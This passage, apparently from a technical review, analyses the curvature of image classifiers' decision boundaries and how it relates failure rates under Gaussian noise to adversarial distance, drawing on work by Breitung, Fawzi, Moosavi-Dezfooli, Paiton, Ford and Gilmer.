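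Breitung has replied to both papers. In *MCMC Enhanced FORM Estimates and Subset Simulation* he argues that the main example of Katafygiotis and Zuev misidentifies the design point. They consider a bowl-shaped region in 1,000 dimensions, in which failure occurs when

x_1 + 0.025(x_2² + … + x_1000²) < 20.27,

and they take the tip of the bowl, 20.27 noise units from the origin, as the design point. But the origin satisfies the inequality, so the nearest failing point is the origin itself. For a classifier, this would be an input that is already misclassified before any noise is added. Breitung later thanked two colleagues, in *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021), for confirming that the 2008 study contains an error.

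Breitung is right about the definition, and exchanging the safe and failing sides does not fix the example. Distance times curvature at the tip would then be −20.27 × 0.05, or −1.01. This is slightly below −1, the lowest value a nearest point can have, so points slightly to the side of the tip are closer to the origin.

The example still shows how little the shape near the origin can matter. The origin lies deep inside the failure region, but fewer than one draw in a thousand fails, because the noise lands about 32 units to the side, where the bowl's curvature leaves it outside that region.

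Arguing against Valdebenito and colleagues, Breitung concedes that curvature-corrected estimates get worse as the dimension grows, but he rejects the conclusion that design points are irrelevant. In his view, poor approximations built on design points show only that better approximations are needed. He also values design points because they show what causes a failure, which a simulated probability does not. In his earlier essay, *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, he grants that finding design points is not enough in high dimensions and suggests adding methods that reduce the number of variables.

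In the worked example, the design point's distance alone gives a failure rate of 1% for two boundaries whose true rates are 0.14% and 4.8%, so the critics are right that it can mislead. But the distance and the sum of the curvatures at the design point together give both rates almost exactly, as Breitung's argument suggests. His defence is weaker when the boundary changes shape between the design point and where the noise lands, because no measurement at the design point can detect that change.

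Schorlepp and Grafke (2025), in *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*, also argue that the method can work in high dimensions. They study systems pushed by random forcing, where a finer time grid means more random variables. When the strength of the forcing does not depend on the state of the system, the curvature terms have a finite sum even with infinitely many variables, so adding more variables barely changes the estimate. The effect of curvature therefore depends on how the curvatures add up, not on the number of variables alone. They warn that the estimate can be inaccurate when the failure region has a complicated shape, and they recommend it as a first step before sampling, not as a replacement.

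### Computing the factor for a large network

The curvatures come from H, the Hessian of the margin g at the design point. With P denoting projection onto the tangent directions, the principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of

PHP / ‖∇g‖,

leaving out the zero eigenvalue that belongs to the normal direction. Breitung's factor is therefore one divided by the square root of the determinant of I + ‖r*‖PHP/‖∇g‖, where I is the identity matrix.

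For a CIFAR-10 image, H has about 9 million entries, which a computer can store easily. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so H would have about 23 billion entries and take up about 90 gigabytes in single precision. Computing all its eigenvalues would take a great deal of computation.

Iterative eigenvalue methods avoid building the matrix because they only need to multiply H by chosen vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient ∇g changes when the input moves in direction v. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients for training, gives this product with a few times the computation needed for one gradient. Repeated products yield the eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value, and a limited number of these approximates the determinant well if the rest are small enough to ignore. Schorlepp and colleagues used this approach to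 estimate the probability of extreme strain in a simulated three-dimensional turbulent flow. Schorlepp and Grafke found that a finer time grid does not increase the number of times they must solve the equations.

The leading eigenvalues are not enough to estimate the failure probability if the curvature is spread thinly over thousands of directions. In the worked example with a product of +0.001 in every direction, Breitung's formula gives a 5% reduction in the failure rate using only the hundred largest eigenvalues, but a 78% reduction using all of them. Schorlepp and Grafke meet a related difficulty when the strength of the forcing depends on the state of the system. The usual formula then no longer scales, so they have to calculate a trace (a sum of eigenvalues) separately from a modified determinant.

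Estimating the sum of the curvatures takes little compute. If v is a vector of independent standard normal components, the average of vᵀPHPv/‖∇g‖ is exactly Σκ_i. In the worked example, a single random vector gives the sum to within about 2.6%, which requires one Hessian-vector product. Curvatures of mixed sign need more vectors, because the sum is then small compared with the random error of the estimate. The sum determines the position of the shifted plane. If a few directions are strongly curved, one can find their eigenvalues individually, move the plane to account for all the other directions, and average over the strongly curved ones.

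We can also use the eigenvalues to check the attack that found the design point. If the displacement r meets the boundary at a right angle but some product ‖r‖κ_i is below −1, another failure near the design point is closer to the input, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the direction to search. If every product is above −1, no failure right around the design point is closer, but there may be a closer one elsewhere.

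The scores of a ReLU network are linear within each region, so their Hessian is zero there and the formulas give the flat estimate, however much the boundary bends where regions meet. A useful curvature has to come from a smoothed version of the network, or from how far the boundary departs from its tangent plane over a finite distance. For noise, the most relevant distance is one comparable to σ√d.

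## Measured curvature of trained classifiers

To correct an estimate that assumes a flat decision boundary for a particular image, we need the boundary's principal curvatures κ_i at the nearest failure. Researchers have measured such curvatures in trained networks since 2017, but with different definitions and opposite sign conventions, so we need to convert their results before drawing conclusions about failure in noise.

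### The shape operator

Near a boundary point where the correct class c ties with a single rival class k, the margin g equals the score difference F = f_c − f_k. The gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the correct side, so n = ∇F/‖∇F‖ is a unit normal.

A surface is curved where its normal turns. If we move along the boundary in a tangent direction v, the normal turns at the rate

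PHv / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − nnᵀ,

where H is the Hessian of F and P removes any component along the normal. Up to a sign convention, the map from v to this rate of turning is the shape operator, whose eigenvalues are the κ_i. This is where the earlier formula PHP/‖∇g‖ comes from.

We can check the formula on a ball-shaped failure set with centre a and radius R. The function F = ‖x − a‖² − R² is positive outside the ball. On the surface, its gradient has length 2R and its Hessian is 2I, so the formula gives +1/R in every tangent direction, as it should for an input outside the ball. Many geometry textbooks put a minus sign in front of the operator, which reverses the sign of the result.

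Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, derive the operator differently, by writing the boundary as the graph of a function of d − 1 variables. They argue that projecting the Hessian, as earlier papers did, gives wrong curvatures, but their test on spheres doesn't count against the formula above. In all nine cases they tried, the formula's average error on a sphere of radius R in n dimensions is 1/(nR). This is exactly the error one gets by counting the zero eigenvalue along the normal as if it should have been 1/R, so the other n − 1 eigenvalues are correct. They also test a version that doesn't divide by the gradient's length inside P. That version is wrong unless the gradient has length 1.

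### Kinks in ReLU networks

H is zero inside every linear region of a ReLU network, so the network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the second derivative does not exist. A ball made of thousands of tiny flat facets also has zero curvature at almost every point, but noise much larger than the facets causes failure about as often as it would with a smooth ball. The zero curvature at individual points is therefore correct, but it does not help predict failure.

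A finite step gives a more useful estimate of curvature, but the estimate depends on the step size. Suppose the boundary has a single kink and recedes from the input by 0.01·|t| at sideways distance t. A paraboloid that recedes by the same amount at t = 0.1 has curvature 0.2, while one that matches at t = 1 has curvature 0.02. Averaging the second derivative over Gaussian steps from the kink, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives 0.08. An isolated kink therefore has a curvature only relative to a chosen scale and averaging method. With many small, closely spaced kinks, as on the faceted ball, the estimate settles near 1/R once the step is much longer than a facet. Measurements at several scales are therefore needed to check whether the estimate is stable.

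Another approach is to replace ReLU with a smooth activation. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(bz))/b, approaches ReLU as the sharpness b grows. Its second derivative peaks at b/4, with a width of about 3.5/b, and the area under the peak is always 1, so smoothing spreads the same total change in slope over a wider interval. At b = 1,000 the peak is 250 high, yet softplus never differs from ReLU by more than 0.0007. Two networks with practically identical outputs can therefore have curvatures of zero and several hundred at the same point.

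At b = 1, softplus is a substantially different function, and a network that uses it has to be trained with it. *Efficient training of low-curvature neural networks* (2022) illustrates the effect on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. The standard network, with b = 1,000, has an irregular boundary, while the low-curvature network, with b = 1, has a very regular one. The low-curvature network uses a centred version of softplus that stays near the origin and becomes linear as b shrinks.

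Paiton and colleagues trained networks with ELU units for their curvature measurements. An ELU unit passes positive signals unchanged and replaces a negative signal z with e^z − 1. They call this activation twice differentiable, which is true except at zero, where the second derivative jumps from 1 to 0. The jump is finite, so the curvature stays finite. They found that changing the activation made little difference to accuracy, with or without an attack. But their measurements describe ELU networks, and it is an assumption that the curvature of a ReLU network trained on the same data would match.

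### Shared curved directions and universal perturbations

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images for two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. Most of the 3,071 curvatures per image were close to zero, and the boundary was clearly curved in only a few directions.

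Curvatures close to zero can still change the failure rate in noise substantially. In the earlier example, an average ‖r*‖κ_i of +0.001 cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.14%, yet an average that small would be nearly invisible on a plot of individual curvatures.

The curved directions turned out to be much the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the ones they had in common. At 1,000 unseen images, the boundary was much more curved in the leading shared directions than in random ones. The leading directions look like small, localised patterns of stripes. The first 200 of them span a subspace that holds far more of a typical adversarial perturbation than chance would put there:

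| Type of change | Share of its length inside the subspace, LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The figure for random noise matches the value expected from geometry, √(200/3,072) = 0.255. About 41% of the squared length of LeNet's adversarial perturbations lies in 6.5% of the dimensions. Noise confined to the subspace also caused many more errors than noise of the same length outside it.

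These shared directions help to explain universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify most images it is added to. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations, measuring distances in units of ‖r*‖ for both.

In the first, the boundary near each image is flat, and the normals for different images all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v of length at most √(em)/δ such that adding or subtracting v fools the network on a fraction 1 − δ of images. For m = 50 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 117. Random noise needs a length of only about √3,072, or 55, so the bound from the flat explanation is not useful here.

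In the second, the boundary bends toward the input along most directions of an m-dimensional subspace, and does so for nearly all images. Suppose that at sideways distance t it has come closer by at least kt². Then a universal perturbation exists with length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / k + 1/√k.

With m = 50, δ = 0.1 and k = 0.1, the limit is 6.6, about an eighth of the length of random noise. The perturbation fools the network on at least 90% of images, minus an allowance for directions in the subspace that don't bend enough. In the proof, v is a random vector from the subspace. A boundary that curves toward the input can be reached by moving in either direction along v, so the same vector works for images whose boundary normals point in different directions. Because the curvature at a nearest point is limited, k can't exceed ½.

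To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the projected Hessians at 100 CIFAR-10 images for LeNet and used the leading eigenvectors to define a subspace. When the subspace was small, the boundary at unseen images bent toward the input on average across it. Random vectors from the subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, though they were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. An earlier algorithm for universal perturbations needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a comparable rate. Vectors drawn from a subspace of normals did worse. The experiment is good evidence that bending toward the input matters for an attacker who must use one pattern for every image, but it covers only one small network.

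### Curvature of the loss and training for low curvature

Many papers report the curvature of the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For two classes, the usual loss is ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−F)). If q is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, the Hessian of the loss is

q(1 − q)∇F∇Fᵀ − qH.

The first term is present even when F is linear and the boundary is a plane. If ‖∇F‖ is 10, a linear classifier has a loss curvature of 25 along the normal at the boundary, and 0.66 at a point where F is 5. Doubling all the scores would quadruple the curvature at the boundary without moving the boundary. To recover the boundary's own curvature from the loss, we can project the loss Hessian onto the tangent directions, which removes the first term. At the boundary, the eigenvalues of the projected Hessian divided by ‖∇ℓ‖ are exactly the κ_i with their signs reversed. Papers that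 report the eigenvalues of the unprojected loss Hessian are therefore not measuring the boundary's curvature.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the curvature of the loss to study adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on DeepFool examples. They estimated the loss Hessian at 100 test images from the change in gradient over a finite step, partly because the scores of a ReLU network show no curvature over an infinitesimal one. The extra training greatly reduced the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the decision boundary also looked flatter when plotted in random planes.

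The flatter loss also made simple attacks nearly as effective as elaborate ones. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively. Attacks that follow the gradient are more reliable when the gradient barely changes along the way, so attack distances are probably more accurate for such networks.

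To explain the link between flatness and robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the loss as exactly quadratic around the image. If the loss must rise by an amount a before the label changes, and ν is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, then

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖∇ℓ‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νa/‖∇ℓ‖²) − 1).

With a and ‖∇ℓ‖ both equal to 1, the bound is close to 1 for tiny ν, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.33 for ν = 12. A loss that curves upward reaches the failure level at a shorter distance. The theorem relates curvature at the image to the distance of the nearest failure. Given that distance, the κ_i determine how often noise causes a failure.

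They then asked whether flattening the loss is enough to produce robustness by itself. Their method, CURE, trains on ordinary images and adds the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²

for a step of length set by h in direction z. Averaged over Gaussian z, the penalty approximates the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Only a few eigenvalues are large, so CURE saves computation by choosing directions known to have high curvature. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the attacked figures for a 20-step attack that changes pixels by up to 8 levels.

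| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training without using any adversarial examples, so a flatter loss is probably a cause of robustness and not just a side effect. This doesn't show that a flatter boundary is the cause, because the penalty would also make the scores of a linear classifier less steep, and its boundary is already flat. One measurement suggests that the steepness of the scores also contributes to the loss's curvature in real networks. The cosine between the loss gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, and a nearly linear F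 would produce such an alignment.

### Fifty perpendicular directions to failure

Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundary itself, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images (ten from each class) and two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. For each architecture, they compared a network trained in the ordinary way with one trained on adversarial examples.

For each image, they searched for the nearest failure, then for the nearest one among perturbations perpendicular to the first, then among those perpendicular to the first two, and so on, keeping pixels within their legal range. They stopped at 50 directions, which the search reached for all 100 images. As with any attack, the distances are upper bounds. The table shows how many of the images had a failure within a given distance along the first and the tenth direction, calculated from the accuracies they report for the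 ResNet-50 pair.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A single flat boundary can't produce these numbers. If the first direction is the normal to a plane, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the plane and never reaches it. An inexact search might instead pick ten mutually perpendicular directions that each point partly toward the plane. But the squared components of the unit normal along them add up to at most 1, so if all ten reach the plane within 0.25, the plane is at most 0.25/√10, or about 0.08, away. For about 40 of the images, the search found ten directions that reach a failure within 0.25 but no failure within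 0.1, so either it missed a failure within 0.08 each time or the boundary is not a single plane.

Having several rival classes doesn't explain it either. With ten classes and linear scores, the boundary has at most nine flat pieces, so an exact search would run out of directions after nine. The failure set must therefore reach around the image in some other way. The boundary may curve toward the input. For instance, if ‖r*‖κ is −0.5 in some direction perpendicular to r*, a paraboloid boundary crosses that direction at a distance of 2‖r*‖. Or separate parts of the failure set may lie on different sides of the image.

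Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions within each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The distance grew smoothly but less than proportionally as they added dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. They take this as evidence against sharp spikes in the boundary and against the early idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. They left out directions where the boundary lies outside the allowed pixel range. The included directions made up at least 40% of the sample for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one, and the boundary may well be farthest away in the ones left out. A boundary made of two flat pieces at right angles would also pass this test, since the distance along the diagonal to the corner is only 1.4 times the distance straight to either piece.

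Curvature was measured on the ResNet-50 networks, using 50 of the images and ten boundary points per image. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. Curvatures were larger within the subspaces found by the attack than within random subspaces. This gap would be expected if the boundary curves in only a few directions, because that curvature hardly shows up in random directions, as in the plane sections that Fawzi and colleagues drew in 2016.

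Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and the effect was clearest in the adversarial subspaces. Curvature depended much more on training method than on architecture or accuracy. A smaller run on WideResNet-70, with ten images and eight directions, gave largely the same results, as did networks trained on MNIST. For over 95% of the MNIST images, however, the search found fewer than 30 directions.

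*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) reports the same association over a wider range of models. All 17 networks trained for adversarial or certified robustness had lower estimated boundary curvature than the standard network of the same design, at every distance tested. The estimate has no sign, so it can't show whether the standard boundaries bend toward or away from images.

A flatter boundary doesn't necessarily make the flat estimate more accurate. The curvature factor depends on the products ‖r*‖κ_i, and adversarial training increases ‖r*‖ as it reduces κ_i. In the table above, the median distance to failure rises from a little over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. If the curvatures fell by less than a factor of five, the correction would be larger after adversarial training than before. Paiton and colleagues plot their curvatures but don't tabulate them, so their published numbers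 aren't enough to tell whether this happens.

### Toward the image or away from it

Paiton and colleagues call curvature positive when the boundary bends toward the image. They note that, at the nearest boundary point, positive curvature must have a radius larger than the distance to the boundary. That limit applies to negative κ_i, so their sign convention is the reverse of the one used here. They find that the mean curvature near test images tends to be negative for ordinary networks. The average κ_i therefore tends to be positive, which means the boundary bends away from the image and noise should cause failures less often than the flat estimate predicts.

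Fawzi and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2017, although their paper is inconsistent about the sign of the curvature. The text describes a bias toward negative curvature near natural images. The formulas leave the sign open, but the detection algorithm computes curvature from a rival class's score minus the assigned class's score, the reverse of F, and treats a negative average as the mark of a clean image. Together, these two facts imply that the average κ_i is positive. One table reverses the labels and reports "positive" average curvature for clean images, in 97% of cases for LeNet and 94% for NiN. The percentages are informative whichever label is right, because the sign flipped for 96% and 93% of images that an attack had moved just across the boundary, where the same surface bends the opposite way relative to the image. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of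 deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), a revised version of the paper, states that the sign is chosen relative to the data point and reports that the bias also appears on ImageNet.

Other observations are also consistent with a boundary that bends away from the image. A boundary can bend this way only if the region with the correct label is not convex. For ImageNet networks, Fawzi and colleagues found that random mixtures of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but that mixtures of five or more usually lost it, so the regions are not convex. In the 2016 experiments with random subspaces, the perturbations were slightly longer than a flat boundary would require, which is also consistent with a boundary that recedes a little.

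The decision boundary curves the opposite way along the shared directions behind universal perturbations. This is consistent with the average curvature, because these directions are few and the average covers thousands. Suppose that in the running example ‖r*‖κ_i is −0.2 in ten directions and +0.001 in the other 3,061. An attacker could exploit the ten, but the products sum to about +1.06, so the failure rate is about 0.6% instead of 1%. Without the 3,061 slight curvatures, the ten would raise the rate to about 3%. Measuring only the largest curvatures would therefore suggest that curvature raises the failure rate, when it lowers it.

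The mean curvature also makes bending a less plausible explanation for the surplus of failures that Sutton and colleagues saw under long random perturbations. Better explanations are that the failure set has separate parts and that attacks overstated the distance. The boundary could bend away from the image around each part, as the curvature measurements suggest, while the parts lie on many sides of the image, as the fifty perpendicular directions suggest. Each part would then add failures, but the curvature at the nearest failure wouldn't reveal the other parts. For example, if one flat piece lies 0.1 from an image and nine others, at right angles to it and to each other, lie at 0.15, noise with σ = 0.05 causes a failure about 3.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the nearest piece alone.

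## What error rates in noise say about adversarial distance

If the decision boundary is a plane, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Ford and colleagues used this relation to test whether adversarial examples are closer than networks' error rates in noise would suggest. The nearest errors they could find were about as far away as expected for a flat boundary, so they saw no need to assume anything strange about the boundary.

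### The test at a 1% error rate

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, it would be 2.33σ away. They compared this distance with the distance to the nearest failure found by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back within an allowed radius of the image whenever it steps outside. On CIFAR-10 they tested an ordinary network, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained on adversarial examples. They had no adversarially trained network for ImageNet because nobody had released a robust one.

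They plotted median values for groups of 50 images, and most groups lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary. Noise training mainly raised the noise level that images could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the nearest failure. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction. Its failures were farther away than 2.33σ, so noise caused errors more often than that distance would suggest.

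The boundary may bend toward the image, or PGD may have missed nearer failures. Several rival classes could also explain part of the gap, because even with linear scores, errors shared among nine rivals would allow a distance of up to 3.06σ. The search stopped at a distance of 1, which can only make recorded distances too short, so the true deviation may be larger than the plotted one.

A small change in the distance to the decision boundary greatly changes the probability of an error in noise, so the test supports the flat-boundary approximation only as a rough guide to the size of adversarial perturbations.

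### Three images in detail

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through images, each containing the clean image, a failure found by noise and a failure found by attack. In the main examples, both failures lie in the same connected region, whose edge looks almost straight. The numbers behind the slices fit a straight edge less closely. In the table, the prediction for a flat boundary for the second CIFAR-10 image is calculated from the error rate Ford and colleagues report.

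| Image and wrong label | Noise σ | Draws with that label | Flat prediction | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% or 2.1% | 0.115 or 0.081 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet panda, "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |
| ImageNet panda, "indri" | 0.08 | not reported | none | 0.024 |

The first row has two versions because the published caption is inconsistent. It gives an error rate of 0.21% and a predicted distance of 0.081, but 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%. On either reading, the failure found by the attack is farther away than predicted, though a better attack might have found a closer one.

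The poodle result deviates in the other direction. With a flat boundary at distance 0.189, the network would have classified about 0.9% of the noisy images as poodles, nine times the observed rate. A better attack could only widen this gap. The poodle region must curve away from the tangent plane, or end, before it reaches where the noise lands.

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with a flat boundary. When the attack could choose any wrong label, it changed the panda's label to indri, a kind of lemur, at a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle. If the indri boundary were flat, noise with σ = 0.08 would cross it in 38% of draws. Ford and colleagues do not report how often noise produced that label. If the rate was near 38%, it is consistent with a flat indri boundary, but the poodle errors were a tiny share of all errors and gave no information about the nearest failure. If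 the rate was far lower, the boundary nearest to the image is far from flat.

An error rate for one wrong label can predict only the distance to that label, but an attacker can use whichever wrong label is closest. The 1% test avoids this problem by counting every wrong label. If the indri boundary had been flat, the test would have used a noise level of about 0.01 for the panda, and the prediction would have been correct.

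### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Another argument in the same paper makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell. The inequality concerns the ε-neighbourhood of a failure set, which consists of the set itself and every point within a distance ε of it. If the noise lands in the failure set with probability P_f, it lands in the neighbourhood with probability at least

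Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_f) + ε/σ).

Half-spaces give equality because the ε-neighbourhood of a half-space is the same half-space moved closer by ε. Any other failure set with the same probability has an ε-neighbourhood at least as probable as the half-space's.

To find how far a typical noisy image is from failure, set this expression equal to one half. Since Φ(0) = ½, this happens at

ε = −σΦ⁻¹(P_f).

If P_f is below one half, at least half of all noisy images are therefore within −σΦ⁻¹(P_f) of a failure. (If P_f is above one half, most noisy images are already failures.) With σ = 0.1 and a 1% failure rate, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.233 of a failure and at least 95% are within 0.40. The bound holds for every classifier in any number of dimensions.

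One proof starts from the corresponding fact about spheres. Among all regions that cover a given share of a sphere's surface, a round cap has the smallest neighbourhood. If a sphere in N dimensions has radius √N, and N is much larger than the number of pixel values d, then the first d coordinates of a random point on it are approximately independent standard normal variables. The approximation becomes exact as N grows.

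Let A be the set of points on the sphere whose first d coordinates, multiplied by σ and used as noise, cause a failure. A covers a fraction P_f of the surface. Dropping the other coordinates never increases the distance between two points, so every point within ε/σ of A corresponds to a noisy image within ε of a failure. The probability that a noisy image lies within ε of a failure is therefore at least the fraction of the sphere within ε/σ of A. That fraction is at least as large as it would be if A were a cap covering the same fraction P_f of the surface.

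As N grows, the cap approaches the region where one standard normal coordinate exceeds −Φ⁻¹(P_f). Its neighbourhood is where that coordinate exceeds −Φ⁻¹(P_f) − ε/σ, which has the probability stated above.

### From noisy images back to the clean one

The inequality bounds the distance to failure from noisy images but not from the clean image, which is a single point and so has probability zero under the noise.

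For the ball-shaped safe region described earlier, with a failure rate of 1%, the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest failure. A typical noisy image is only 0.17 from one, as the inequality requires.

If the boundary is a plane, the median noisy image is the same distance from it as the clean image, because noise is as likely to move the image toward the plane as away from it. Even slight curvature makes the two distances differ. In the earlier example where ‖r*‖κ_i is +0.001 in every direction, the clean image is 0.233 from the boundary and the median noisy image is about 0.30. Inferring the clean image's distance from the error rate therefore requires the same assumption as the flat estimate, that the boundary stays close to its tangent plane out to where the noise lands.

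Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from noisy images. They drew 1,000 noisy versions of each test image, attacked each version with 200 steps of PGD and recorded the median distance. For all five networks, these medians were already close to the largest value the inequality allows. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

This close match is weaker evidence for flatness than it might seem. Under noise, a slightly curved boundary acts like a shifted plane, so it also nearly reaches the limit. Even the ball gives a median of 0.17, about 70% of the limit.

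The inequality implies that noisy images can be robust too only if error rates in noise are extremely low. Ford and colleagues calculate that the failure rate at σ = 0.6 would have to be below 10^−15 for the median noisy image to be more than 5 from a failure. Networks had far higher failure rates. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The errors also affected many different images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had a failure rate of at least one in a thousand, which means that half of their noisy versions were within 0.31 of a failure.

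### Failure pockets too small for noise to find

An older view holds that adversarial examples occupy tiny regions that random noise almost never hits. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) makes this part of its definition of an adversarial attack, on the grounds that a few noisy samples would otherwise be enough to find an adversarial example.

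That reasoning fails in high dimensions. Suppose the failure set is a half-space 0.233 from the image. It fills half of the space, so it is not a small pocket. Yet noise in 3,072 dimensions with a typical length of 0.233 has a standard deviation of only 0.0042 per coordinate, and it would reach the half-space less than once in 10^600 draws. We therefore learn almost nothing about how much space the failures occupy when random noise finds no adversarial example at the attack's own distance. A useful test requires longer noise.

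For one CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues averaged many failures found with longer noise. The network still misclassified the average, even though it was 0.33 from the image, about an eighth of the length of a typical noise draw. This always happens when the failures lie in a half-space of errors, because the average of any points in a half-space is also in it. If the failures were in pockets scattered in all directions, the network would usually classify their average correctly.

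This is evidence against scattered pockets around that image, but the isoperimetric inequality does not rule them out in general. For a given error rate, it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, which can be much closer. Rare errors in noise are therefore necessary but not sufficient for noisy images to be robust.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study an artificial problem where both possibilities can be examined. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A random point on the inner sphere behaves much like Gaussian noise around the centre with σ = 1/√500. They prove the matching theorem, in which a spherical cap replaces the half-space. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of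 the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on it to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√500.

They trained 60 networks of three designs with different amounts of data. Wherever they could measure the error rate from a million samples, the average distance to an error was close to this limit. The errors were thus almost as far away as the error rate allowed, so improving these networks' robustness required reducing their error rates.

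Their most accurate networks don't appear in that comparison because they made no errors on a million samples. One of them, a ReLU network trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points, 10 million from each sphere. An attack confined to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. If the errors had formed a cap at that average distance, about 250 of the 10 million inner points would have been misclassified. None were, so this network's errors occupied much less space than the flat picture implies.

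A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, given by

Σα_i z_i² = 1,

where the z_i are the input's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. The network is perfect if all 500 coefficients α_i lie between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, most of them were outside this range, but 20 million random points again produced no errors. A random point has similar squared coordinates along every axis, so the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can move the point toward an axis with a bad coefficient, where they no longer do. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

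These results show that ordinary training can produce failures that tens of millions of random tests miss. But data on two spheres are much simpler than photographs, so we cannot infer from these results how common pockets are in image classifiers.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, raises a different objection: the data can make adversarial errors unavoidable even for a classifier with no ordinary test errors. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a share q of the images can be paired across the classes so that an attacker could change both images in a pair into the same picture. Any classifier gives that picture a single label, so it must fail on at least one image of each pair, and its error under attack is at least q/2. This bound does not contradict the argument from noise, because a classifier that makes no errors on clean images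 can still fail in noise.

### Defences that help against only one kind of error

If attacks and noise reveal the same failures, a defence that moves the boundary farther from the inputs should also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, including JPEG compression, random resizing and methods that remove noise from the input. These defences had mostly made the gradient useless to the attacker, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test would have raised doubts about them early on.

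An MNIST network trained on adversarial examples is an exception to the pattern. It resisted attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Earlier research had found that this network learned to apply a threshold to the pixels. If the threshold is 0.5, an attack that changes black and white pixels by at most 0.3 never crosses it, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 crosses it at about 5% of pixels, or 37 in each image. The network's robustness was specific to one measure of distance, so it is a counterexample to the idea that all kinds of robustness improve together, but it provides little evidence about Euclidean distance.

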